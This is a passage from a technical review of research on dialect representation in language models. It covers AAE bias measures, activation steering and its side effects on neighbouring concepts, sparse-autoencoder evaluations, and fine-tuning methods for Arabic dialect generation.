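Native speakers must also have judged the back-translation natural. A model that ignored dialect would score 1. The six models scored from 0.866 (Gemma) down to 0.525 (Llama), so the sentiment they assigned changed with the variety in 13 to 48% of these tweets.

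For the two lowest-scoring models, Llama and DeepSeek, much of this is probably general instability. The published figures imply that both gave the original and back-translated AAE versions the same label only about half the time, no more often than they did for the original AAE and standard versions. The other four models provide much better evidence of a dialect effect, because they kept their label for more than 90% of the back-translated AAE versions but only 78 to 85% of the standard versions.

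A second measure compares the probabilities of matched continuations. The researchers cut each tweet in two and computed how strongly the model prefers the standard ending s to the AAE ending a, after both a standard beginning S and an AAE beginning A:

bias = [log P(s | S) − log P(a | S)] + [log P(s | A) − log P(a | A)]

The average score was positive for all six models. It was highest for tweets with syntactic features of AAE, especially negative concord, in which several negative words express one negation, as in "ain't nobody". Verb forms such as "we was" and habitual "be" had weaker effects. The comparison is between different tweets, so those with negative concord may also contain more of other AAE features. Changing one feature at a time would better test what triggers the bias. Unusual spellings such as "hadda" lower the probability of an AAE ending after any beginning, so a positive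 score doesn't prove that a model ignores the context.

### Choosing layers for the AAE vector

For steering, the researchers averaged the difference between AAE and standard hidden states over 7,000 pairs and scaled the result to length 1 at each layer. They chose the layers by causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the embeddings of AAE markers in the text, such as "finna" (about to).
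2. Run the model again with the same noise, but restore the original hidden state of those tokens at a single layer.
3. Measure how far this moves the model's preference towards the AAE ending.

They kept the four layers with the largest shift and gave each a weight w in proportion to it, so that

h′ = h + βwv

with β setting the overall strength. This choice of layers reduced the bias more than steering four random layers or the four middle ones. But random layers still achieved about 30 to 70% of the reduction, depending on the model, so the direction has an effect in much of the network.

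The clearest results come from a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the ending that best continues an AAE beginning. The table shows how often it picked the AAE ending:

| Model | Unsteered | Few-shot prompt | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
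| Gemma | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

The few-shot prompt included four solved examples, and the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Steering beat both in every model, but on other measures its lead over fine-tuning was sometimes negligible. For example, Mistral's perplexity on AAE text was 77.3 with steering and 78.1 with fine-tuning, and the margins of error were wide.

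The percentages also depend on where the researchers cut the tweets. In the audit, cutting them exactly in the middle raised Phi-4's rate of AAE choices from 40% to 60% without any steering, because a mismatched ending often repeated or omitted a word where the two parts met. All the methods were tested on the same items, so their ranking is sound, but the absolute rates are not a good estimate of how often a model prefers AAE.

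Steering raised perplexity on standard English text by less than 5% in five models and by 19.4% in Phi-3. At the highest steering strength, however, Phi-4's perplexity on standard text rose from 26.5 to 45.2, and it picked the matching ending after a standard beginning 68% of the time, down from 89%.

Three native speakers then compared free continuations of 200 AAE texts, with and without steering. They preferred the steered version's dialect in 73% of judgments and the unsteered version's in 10%. They flagged the steered version as exaggerated in 5% of cases and the unsteered version in 35%. The raters belonged to the research team but didn't know which version was which.

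Unlike the Arabic experiments, this study has only one dialect vector. It can't show whether the vector represents AAE in particular or casual online English in general, because the standard translations may also be more formal than the AAE text.

### Reading a language and controlling it

Steering may not be able to change the language at the same layers where a probe can identify it. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained linear probes to tell English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese apart in six models. At the embedding layer, the probes did no better than guessing. One layer later, their average accuracy ranged from 93% to almost 100%, depending on the model. The probes used only each sentence's last token, which was probably often a punctuation mark, so accuracy may have jumped because attention had added information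 from the rest of the sentence.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tried to control the output language of seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer and pair of languages, Srivastav took the principal component that best separated the two languages and added it to the residual stream. In Qwen 3.5 2B, which has 24 layers, turning English output into Chinese worked well mainly in layers 17 to 23, while turning Chinese into English worked across a much wider range. Turning English into Spanish was effective in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. The best layers differed in other models.

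The effect of steering depends on the vector's direction, not just its length. At layer 18, steering from English made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, while a random vector of the same length made only 2.7% Chinese. When the model was already writing Chinese, removing the direction in the early and middle layers changed almost nothing, but removing it at the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. Adding a direction can therefore switch the output language even at a layer where the model doesn't depend on that direction.

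Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. In Qwen 3.5 9B, 82.5% of the attempts to turn Chinese into English succeeded without degenerating into repetition, compared with 6.6% in the other direction. Chinese and Spanish showed no consistent difference. Elozeiri and colleagues always steered away from MSA, the dominant variety in Arabic text, which would be the harder direction if dialects behave like languages in this respect.

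Close languages may also be harder to control. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, steered small models back to English after a prompt that switched languages halfway. A classifier using only the first principal component identified the language with 96 to 100% accuracy, and did worst on English and Spanish. That pair was also the hardest to control in Llama 3.2 1B. The best setting reduced an index of language mixing from 0.62 to 0.11 for English and Spanish, and to 0.03 or below when the other language was Chinese, Russian or Hindi. Of these four languages, only Spanish shares the Latin alphabet with English, so script may explain the difference. Small changes in steering strength could also turn fluent text into repetition.

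A large distance between two sets of hidden states doesn't guarantee that steering will work well either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how well separated the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. If the same is true of dialects, researchers can't use separability alone to pick the most steerable pair or the best layer for steering.

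## Side effects of steering on neighbouring concepts

In the Arabic steering experiments, the Syrian vector made text more Levantine without making it more Syrian relative to the neighbouring dialects. Researchers call such unintended changes off-target effects. Some result from the geometry of the hidden states.

### The geometry of a push

Let d₁ and d₂ be directions of length 1 for two concepts. The reading of the second concept is h · d₂, the position of the hidden state along its direction. Steering the first concept with strength α changes that reading to

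(h + αd₁) · d₂ = h · d₂ + α(d₁ · d₂)

Since both directions have length 1, d₁ · d₂ is their cosine similarity. If it is 0.6, a push of size 5 along d₁ raises the neighbour's reading by 5 × 0.6 = 3. The same push changes the reading of every concept whose direction is not at right angles to d₁.

One remedy is to remove the part of d₁ that lies along d₂ and push along what remains. Rescaled to length 1, this new direction has a cosine similarity of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 with d₁, so a push of 5 moves the target by 4 and doesn't move the neighbour. But if d₁ and d₂ have a similarity of 0.98, as in the earlier example of two dialects, the same push moves the target by only about 1. A push large enough to make up for this may damage the text.

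This calculation holds only at the layer where the steering vector is added. Later layers transform the result before it reaches the output, so experiments are needed to measure how well the geometry predicts what a model writes.

### Overlapping word meanings

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline tested the prediction on 28 scales of meaning, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one word's input embedding from the other's, normalized each difference to length 1 and averaged the results to get a direction. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with Americans' ratings of those words at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Many pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, mostly for scales on which people's ratings also correlate.

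They then shifted the embedding of one word at a time. For example, they moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The model's answer shifted towards "kind". Across all pairs of scales, this off-target effect grew linearly with the cosine similarity of the two directions. It averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in Gemma 3 1B, and was smaller but still clear in the 12B and 27B versions.

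Whitening, the rescaling that Park and colleagues used, reduces such effects by making directions more nearly orthogonal, but it also lowered the correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the overlap is part of the meaning, because people think of soft things as kind, and a "kind" direction without what it shares with "soft" no longer matches what they mean by the word. The drop is evidence against whitening, which alters all directions at once. Correcting for a single neighbour might do less harm, but removing everything Levantine from an Egyptian direction could still make it favour words found only in Egypt over the words Egyptians use most.

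### Side effects that cosine similarity misses

Cosine similarity predicts side effects less well for whole behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours one at a time in each of three models, and had another language model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The best version of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

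Steering towards one concept often affects a second concept differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. Cosine similarity is the same whichever concept is steered, so it can't fully predict these side effects. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

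Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by separating the direction that steers a behaviour from the one that detects it:

predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, and rⱼ holds the weights of a linear probe that detects behaviour j a few layers later. The matrix W, fitted on unsteered text, estimates how a change at the steered layer carries over to the probed layer. The simple calculation above is the special case in which W is the identity and the same direction is used for steering and detection. Swapping i and j gives a different number. For the largest predicted effects, the formula predicted the correct sign 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

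A single pattern, long and elaborate answers against terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects.

### Features that look separate but don't steer separately

Nobody knows exactly which concepts ordinary text contains, so Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has a known voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To correlate two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, they added copies of sentences that had both. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

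One type they tested was designed to separate concepts. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the difference between two texts' hidden states, because two texts may differ in only a few concepts. Two descriptions of spectacle frames, for example, may differ only in colour and material. The researchers prove that this method recovers the individual concepts under certain conditions, one of which is that no two concepts always change together. Training only on pairs of Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) sentences would violate this condition if dialect and formality both changed in every pair.

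By the usual correlational measures, the latents in all these autoencoders looked well separated. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten latents. Mueller and colleagues then took the latent that best matched each property, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how far every property moved:

selectivity = shift in the target / total shift in the values of all other concepts

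These are the average selectivities when the correlation between two properties in the training text was 0.1 and 0.9:

| Autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each is about half the size of the intended effect. Raising the correlation in the training text had no consistent effect, so it is probably not the main cause of the side effects. The four concepts are largely unrelated, and close neighbours may well be harder to steer separately.

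Steering two latents at once moved a concept by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This doesn't show that the latents are independent, because in the simple geometry, steering along d₁ and d₂ together shifts any reading by the sum of the two separate shifts, whatever the angle between the directions. Mueller and colleagues also conclude that a lack of interaction doesn't establish independence.

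### Labels that describe when a latent is active

Researchers usually name a latent after the texts that activate it most, then check the name by steering at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) varied the strength and also steered several latents together. In Qwen3 1.7B, one latent was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Amplifying it reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%, although the label implied an increase, and the model began to write about contemplation and introspection. Suppressing the latent also reduced disclaimers.

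Most of the musing answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for varied wording. The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where suppressing a similar latent reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Almost 90% of these answers passed the same check. This case is the main evidence for such switches, since a screen of 50 latents in Qwen found no other coherent example.

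Suppressing several latents together can also have an effect that suppressing any one of them does not. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three nearly orthogonal Qwen latents together, the model filled parts of recipes and instructions with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the hidden states equally. It also happened in 1 of 90 answers when a single latent was suppressed to the same degree, so the evidence that the combination matters is weaker than the comparison with random directions suggests.

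Amplifying a latent that is active on Egyptian Arabic text could produce some other kind of informal Arabic. If hedging has mixed a neighbouring dialect into the latent's direction, amplifying it could push the output towards both dialects.

### The dispute over AxBench

Sparse autoencoders also have to compete with simpler ways of controlling a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared them on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one bad rating drags it down. A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in text:

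| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing latents with labelled examples made them much better at detecting concepts but no better at steering. Wu and colleagues partly attribute this to their concepts, which came from automatically generated descriptions that were often about single tokens instead of broader ideas.

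In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced those descriptions with tags that people had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and tuned the steering strength for each. In Gemma 2 9B, the latents from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. The method didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

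AxBench tested a sample of latents with their existing descriptions, while the reply tested the latents that best matched common, simple tags. These tags were probably easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them, whereas the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. The reply shows that well-chosen latents can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but it doesn't show that they beat fine-tuning on the same concepts or measure the difference between averages.

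Neither study tested whether steering a concept also affects closely related ones. AxBench included related words used in a different sense, but only in the detection test. Its steering score measures whether the concept appears, so an "Egyptian" latent that made the text equally Levantine could still get the maximum score.

Some of the reply's examples suggest that a latent can produce a neighbour of the concept it is named after. Steering with the "cavalry" latent put a horse into an answer about a chicken, and steering with the "spain" latent produced Spanish comments in computer code. The judge gave both answers zero for the named concept. Jørgensen and Hansen count these scores as errors, but the "cavalry" latent may just make the model mention horses.

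### Steering between close neighbours

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) tested close neighbours directly in *AutoLexSteer*, using pairs such as "treasury" and "bank" or "shame" and "guilt". They gave the model clues to each word, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". Subtracting one word's average hidden state from the other's largely cancels what the shared clues contribute, as in the proposed vector from Aleppo to Beirut.

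Wang and colleagues used vectors to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 15 target words, and a language model rated the shift towards the target from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.28 for sentence openings that already suited the target, 0.66 for those that suited its neighbour and 0.18 for unrelated ones. The vectors turned "treasury" into "bank" only part of the time. A vector averaged over several such pairs also worked on related words that the researchers hadn't used to build it. They present this as useful generalisation, but it is a side effect for anyone who wants to steer one word without affecting its neighbours.

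Side effects also depend on the baseline that researchers subtract to compute concept vectors. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered texts about one mathematical concept towards a broader concept that includes it, as monoids include groups. When the baseline was texts on general mathematics, the concept vectors in a 32-billion-parameter model had an average cosine similarity of 0.75. Adding the broader concept's vector raised that concept's reading by 0.27 standard deviations and the narrower concept's by 0.23. When the baseline was the average over all concepts, the vectors' average similarity was close to zero, and the increases were 0.20 and 0.05.

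Dialect researchers could do the same by subtracting the average of all the dialects instead of MSA. The resulting vectors would share less of the general shift towards informality, but they might also be worse at turning MSA into dialect.

Even with the better baseline, the broader concept typically ranked only 17th to 48th among 136 concepts by how far its reading moved. Some of this imprecision comes from the readings, because the broader concept ranked only 44th to 86th when Gangloff inserted real sentences about it into unsteered text. A dialect study would need the same check, because a rise in the Lebanese score after steering with a Syrian vector isn't necessarily a side effect if real Syrian sentences also raise that score.

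## Fine-tuning experiments that pull language varieties apart

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so researchers can use it to test whether a model writes better dialect when it stores the dialects farther from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Elshabrawy and colleagues fine-tuned a small model this way, and its average score on 25 dialects rose from 20.6 to 22.6 out of 100. But that score is a poor measure of dialect, and other studies have found that dialects also benefit from what they share with MSA.

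### Rewriting MSA into 25 dialects

Elshabrawy and colleagues first tested four existing models. Each received MSA sentences from the MADAR corpus and had to rewrite them in the dialect of a named city, such as Cairo. For comparison, it also translated from MSA into English and French. These are the chrF++ scores:

| Model | English | French | Average of 25 dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 61.7 | 54.9 | 30.3 |
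| Aya Expanse 8B | 61.5 | 53.9 | 29.6 |
| Jais 30B | 65.2 | 50.6 | 24.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 44.6 | 31.3 | 11.4 |

Jais is the largest of the four and the only one built mainly for Arabic, yet it came third on dialects.

chrF++ measures how much text an output shares with a human translation, the reference. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, defines it as

chrF++ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

P is the share of the output's character sequences and words that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's character sequences and words that also occur in the output. Both are averages over sequences of one to six characters, single words and word pairs. Setting β to 2 gives R more weight, so the score is 0.28 when P is 0.5 and R is 0.25, but 0.42 when the values are swapped. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

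Popović checked the measure against human ratings of translations into English and Russian, which have standard spelling. Arabic dialects don't, so a correct sentence can lose points for spelling a word differently from the reference.

A bigger problem is that chrF++ rewards copying. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (Park, Yu and Kim, 2025) compares two attempts to turn a standard Korean sentence into the dialect of Jeju Island. One was almost identical to the standard sentence and scored 67.82. The other, which was also wrong because it used several forms from other dialects, scored only 36.80. *AlexandriaX 2026* (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from a contest in translating between Arabic varieties, where leaving the source sentence unchanged scored 27.31 and the best system scored 42.15. If copying does about as well on MADAR, Qwen and Aya could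 have scored around 30 by returning the MSA sentence with few changes.

Still, the measure registers large shifts into dialect. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) used chrF, the version that doesn't count word matches, on the MADAR data. GPT-4.1-mini scored 52.2 on Egyptian when the prompt asked for Egyptian and 32.5 when it asked only for Arabic. In a small check with four systems and 100 sentences, chrF also agreed well with human ratings. But *LQM* (2026), a larger comparison covering seven Arabic dialects, found a correlation of only 0.289 between human error ratings and spBLEU, a related measure that counts matching word fragments.

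### Distance from MSA and output quality

Elshabrawy and colleagues then looked at whether the better models keep the varieties farther apart. In two-dimensional maps of the hidden states, sentences grouped by dialect in the middle layers of Qwen and Aya but stayed mixed in Gemma and Jais. Such maps distort distances, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

Elshabrawy and colleagues measured how far the dialect sentences lay from their MSA versions at each layer and correlated this distance with chrF++. A smaller cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) consistently went with better output, especially in the early and middle layers. Straight-line distance had no consistent relation to quality, although Aya did better when it was larger in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that dialects must be close enough to MSA to benefit from it and far enough away to keep their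 own features. Copying could also explain the cosine result, because a dialect that looks like MSA in writing probably has similar hidden states, and a model that outputs MSA scores well on it.

Elshabrawy and colleagues also followed Gemma 3 1B through ordinary fine-tuning on the rewriting task. They measured the angle between the MSA subspace and each dialect's subspace, the set of directions that carries information about that variety. The angle is 0° if two subspaces coincide and 90° if they are completely separate. Both the angle and chrF++ rose during training. They call this strong evidence that separation improves the output, but anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with chrF++. The angles also stayed between about 82° and 90° throughout, so there was little overlap to remove.

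Fine-tuning made all the varieties somewhat harder for a probe to identify from the hidden states, and MSA much harder. The researchers infer that MSA had taken up too much space in the model and that fine-tuning reduced that space. But the prompts name the varieties, so recognising MSA may simply have become less useful.

### Penalising the MSA subspace

To test cause and effect, Elshabrawy and colleagues changed the training of Gemma 3 1B, which they chose because it is small and had the most room to improve. The method has four steps:

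1. Train a linear probe to distinguish MSA from the dialects.
2. Extract the directions that the probe uses and put them in a matrix U. The projection matrix P = UUᵀ then keeps only the part of a hidden state that lies along those directions.
3. Fine-tune the model to rewrite MSA into dialect and dialect into MSA, with a penalty on that part of its hidden states.
4. Every 500 steps, retrain the probe on the current model and update P.

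The loss is

L = L_LM + λ E[‖HP‖₂]

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, H holds the hidden states (a weighted mix of all layers), E is the average, and λ is 0.01. Because the probe has only two classes, the "MSA subspace" has at most two dimensions.

The penalty pulls hidden states towards zero along these directions, which does not always move them away from MSA. If MSA sentences average +3 along the probe's direction and Cairo sentences average +1, moving Cairo to 0 widens the gap. But if MSA averages +1 and Cairo averages −1, moving Cairo to 0 brings it closer to MSA. The formula also doesn't exclude MSA text, which is part of every training example. If the penalty also applies to that text, it erases the difference between the varieties along this direction. Elshabrawy and colleagues still report that their maps show the varieties farther apart than after ordinary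 fine-tuning, so other directions may account for the separation.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the new method for six of the 25 cities:

| Output | Ordinary | With penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 16.92 | 21.81 | +4.89 |
| Riyadh | 23.00 | 26.99 | +3.99 |
| Beirut | 18.49 | 20.24 | +1.75 |
| Rabat | 19.91 | 20.26 | +0.35 |
| Alexandria | 21.88 | 21.30 | −0.58 |
| Algiers | 23.64 | 21.67 | −1.97 |
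| Average of all 25 | 20.59 | 22.58 | +1.99 |
| MSA (from English) | 18.43 | 15.75 | −2.68 |

Scores rose for 21 of the 25 cities. Cairo gained the most, but it had started with the lowest score. Alexandria, also in Egypt, started five points higher and fell slightly, so the two ended half a point apart. Part of Cairo's gain probably made up for an unusually poor baseline.

The five Maghreb cities, in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, lost 0.4 points on average, while the other 20 cities gained 2.6. Elshabrawy and colleagues suggest that the dialects that gained least were already well separated from MSA. This fits the Maghreb results, since the dialects there differ especially strongly from MSA.

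The model's score on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) fell by about 15%, even though its training included rewriting dialect into MSA. This drop was measured only on translation from English.

Elshabrawy and colleagues report no run that penalised a random subspace instead of the one for Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). A penalty on hidden states could improve the output by making it harder for the model to memorise its training sentences. The experiment therefore shows that the training method works on this measure, but not that removing MSA is the reason. Elshabrawy and colleagues call the method computationally intensive and suggest intervening while the model runs, which Elozeiri and colleagues later did with steering vectors.

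### Two meanings of "dominance"

Elshabrawy and colleagues conclude that the dominance of Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) limits dialect output, whereas Sallouh and colleagues found that MSA does not act as an internal hub. Both can be right because they define dominance differently. Sallouh and colleagues consider MSA dominant if hidden states from the dialects resemble MSA more than their own dialect. Elshabrawy and colleagues consider it dominant if overlap with MSA makes it harder for the model to write dialect, which might better be called interference.

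MSA can interfere with a model's Cairo Arabic even if the model doesn't use MSA as a hub. Suppose the average Cairo hidden state has a component of 1 along an MSA direction and 3 along a Cairo direction, while the average MSA state has components of 4 and 0. The two averages are 4.2 apart, so a clustering method could easily assign most Cairo words to Cairo. But the Cairo state's MSA component could still make the MSA word *kam* more likely than the Egyptian *bkam*. Removing that component could improve the output even though the model never converted Cairo Arabic into MSA.

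The studies also tested different models in different situations. Sallouh and colleagues recorded hidden states while models read dialect sentences. Elshabrawy and colleagues had models write dialect with an MSA sentence in the prompt, which makes interference from MSA more likely.

One experiment could test both claims. Researchers would fine-tune several copies of Gemma 3 1B, some with no penalty, some with a penalty on the MSA subspace, and some with an equally strong penalty on a random subspace. They would compute the dominance score of Sallouh and colleagues before and after training, and have native speakers rate the output. If MSA is a hub, its dominance score should start well above the even-spread value of 1/26 and fall as the output improves. If MSA only interferes, the score should stay near 1/26, and the MSA penalty should improve the output more than the random one. If both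 penalties help equally, little of the improvement comes from targeting MSA.

### What dialects gain from sharing

A model that kept Arabic dialects entirely separate from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) couldn't apply what it had learned from MSA to them. In *From FusHa to Folk*, Khalak, Issam and Spanakis measured how much carries over between varieties. They studied encoders, models that analyse a text instead of continuing it. Some had been trained on MSA, some on a single dialect, and others on many varieties. The researchers used linear probes on the encoders' hidden states to label parts of speech, find names and judge sentiment.

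On dialect text, the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) encoder was often competitive at tagging parts of speech and recognizing names, but weaker at classifying sentiment. The researchers say this is because the dialects share much of MSA's syntax and often use MSA for names, whereas sentiment depends on local idioms, spelling and negation. The results for names in Gulf dialects are less certain because the labels came from a model in the same family as the MSA encoder.

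Encoders for dialects spoken nearer to Yemen also generally did better on MSA text. MSA has no home region, so the researchers used Yemen as a stand-in, partly because earlier work had found Yemeni Arabic to be close to Classical Arabic. But the nearer dialects also had more training data, so the study can't fully separate the effects of distance and data. The main Saudi encoder had 2.7 billion tokens and the Egyptian one 1.07 billion, compared with 100 million for the Moroccan and 20 million for the Algerian.

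A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' hidden states for matching sentences:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the hidden states of the two models, and a score of 1 means they match apart from rotation and scale. No dialect encoder reached 0.8 against the MSA encoder. The Saudi encoder was the most similar. The Algerian encoder came second, ahead of the Egyptian one, even though Algeria is far from Yemen and the encoder did poorly on MSA text. Similar hidden states therefore don't guarantee good transfer.

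Training on several dialects hurt performance when a dialect had plenty of text of its own. For Egyptian and Saudi, single-dialect encoders usually beat the general dialect encoders, including one trained on 5.8 billion tokens from many dialects. For Lebanese and Jordanian, whose own encoders had fewer than 4 million tokens each, the general encoders did better. Algerian was an exception, because its encoder often won on its own dialect despite a small training set. The encoders also differ in vocabulary and training settings, which could explain some of these results.

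Training a model on several dialects together seems to help more with understanding dialect than with writing it. For translation from dialect into Modern Standard Arabic, *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025) found that a model trained on several dialects beat an Egyptian-only model by 10.6% on Egyptian.

A similar trade-off exists between whole languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested four ways of bringing other languages' hidden states closer to each other or to English in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy on general knowledge rose by up to 2.3 points across six languages, but accuracy on questions with local answers, such as the emergency phone number, fell by up to 3.4. Steering worked best in the middle layers for general knowledge and in deeper layers for local knowledge. Steering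 both sets of layers reduced the trade-off without eliminating it. If dialects behave the same way, a model might do best if it represented them similarly to MSA in its middle layers and separated them in later ones. The cosine distances that Elshabrawy and colleagues measured in the early and middle layers are compatible with this.

### Training for dialect instead of meaning

Another approach is to teach a model what distinguishes the dialects, without penalising MSA. In *IDIOLEX*, Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained sentence encoders for Arabic and Spanish to represent how a sentence is written and, as far as possible, to ignore what it means. The training text came from regional forums on Reddit. Each pair of sentences got a proximity score of 3 if they came from the same comment, 2 if they shared only an author, 1 if they shared only a dialect community, and 0 if they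 came from different communities.

For a given sentence, the encoder compares two others, i and j, with the loss

max(0, −(rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) + m)

where s is the cosine similarity to the given sentence and m is a margin that grows from 0 to 0.5 during training. Suppose i is by the same author (r = 2), j is from another community (r = 0), and m is 0.5. If i is more similar by only 0.1, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the difference is 0.25. In a second stage, the encoder also learns to predict grammatical and stylistic features taken from dialectology textbooks, which a language model had labelled in the sentences.

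Sentences from the same comment usually share a topic, so the encoder could have learned topics instead of style. To check, Kantharuban and colleagues compared its similarity scores with those of a standard encoder for meaning. The correlation was only 0.09 for Spanish and 0.19 for Arabic.

The parallel sentences in the MADAR corpus provided a stricter test. Average similarity was highest between cities in the same country, lower between countries in the same region and lowest between regions. This is good evidence that the encoder captures dialect independently of meaning. But the encoder may have learned only spelling and vocabulary, since Elshabrawy and colleagues found geographic clusters in the same corpus using chrF++ alone.

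Kantharuban and colleagues then used the encoder to fine-tune language models. They added a term to the usual loss L_CE:

L = L_CE + 0.5(1 − cos(g(h), e))

Here h is the model's average hidden state over the answer, e is the encoder's vector for the correct answer, and g is a learned map between the two spaces. The term rewards hidden states that contain the dialect and style of the answer. The table shows the results for ALLaM, an Arabic model, before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and with the extra term. ADI2 is the automatic dialect score from the steering experiments:

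| Dialect | ADI2 | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 0.26 → 0.49 → 0.54 | 30.7 → 31.8 → 33.2 |
| Egyptian | 0.28 → 0.45 → 0.48 | 33.3 → 33.3 → 36.4 |
| Palestinian | 0.05 → 0.12 → 0.14 | 34.3 → 34.2 → 36.1 |
| Syrian | 0.07 → 0.13 → 0.12 | 33.5 → 35.1 → 34.6 |
| Saudi | 0.04 → 0.11 → 0.11 | 35.4 → 37.3 → 36.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in ADI2. The extra term raised ADI2 further for Moroccan, Egyptian and Palestinian, but not for Syrian or Saudi. In Llama 3.1 8B, the extra term raised both scores for all five dialects.

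The Egyptian row also shows that chrF++ can miss a change of dialect. Ordinary fine-tuning raised ADI2 from 0.28 to 0.45 and left chrF++ at 33.3. But ADI2 can't replace chrF++, because one competing system reached 0.63 on Egyptian with a chrF++ of 5.5. Dialect scores can also favour a method that trains on the features they count. In a Korean experiment, *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) found that artificial training data appeared to work better than real data on one such score, reaching 119.3% of the real-data result, but reached only 72.4% on chrF.

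The Palestinian results suggest that a model can separate dialects while still sharing information between them. The training set had only 743 Palestinian texts but 7,217 from neighbouring Jordan, and Kantharuban and colleagues think their method benefits from related dialects. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts accounts for most of the rise in the Palestinian ADI2 score. Training with and without the Jordanian texts would show how much they contributed.

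## Behavioural tests of dialect use and dialect understanding

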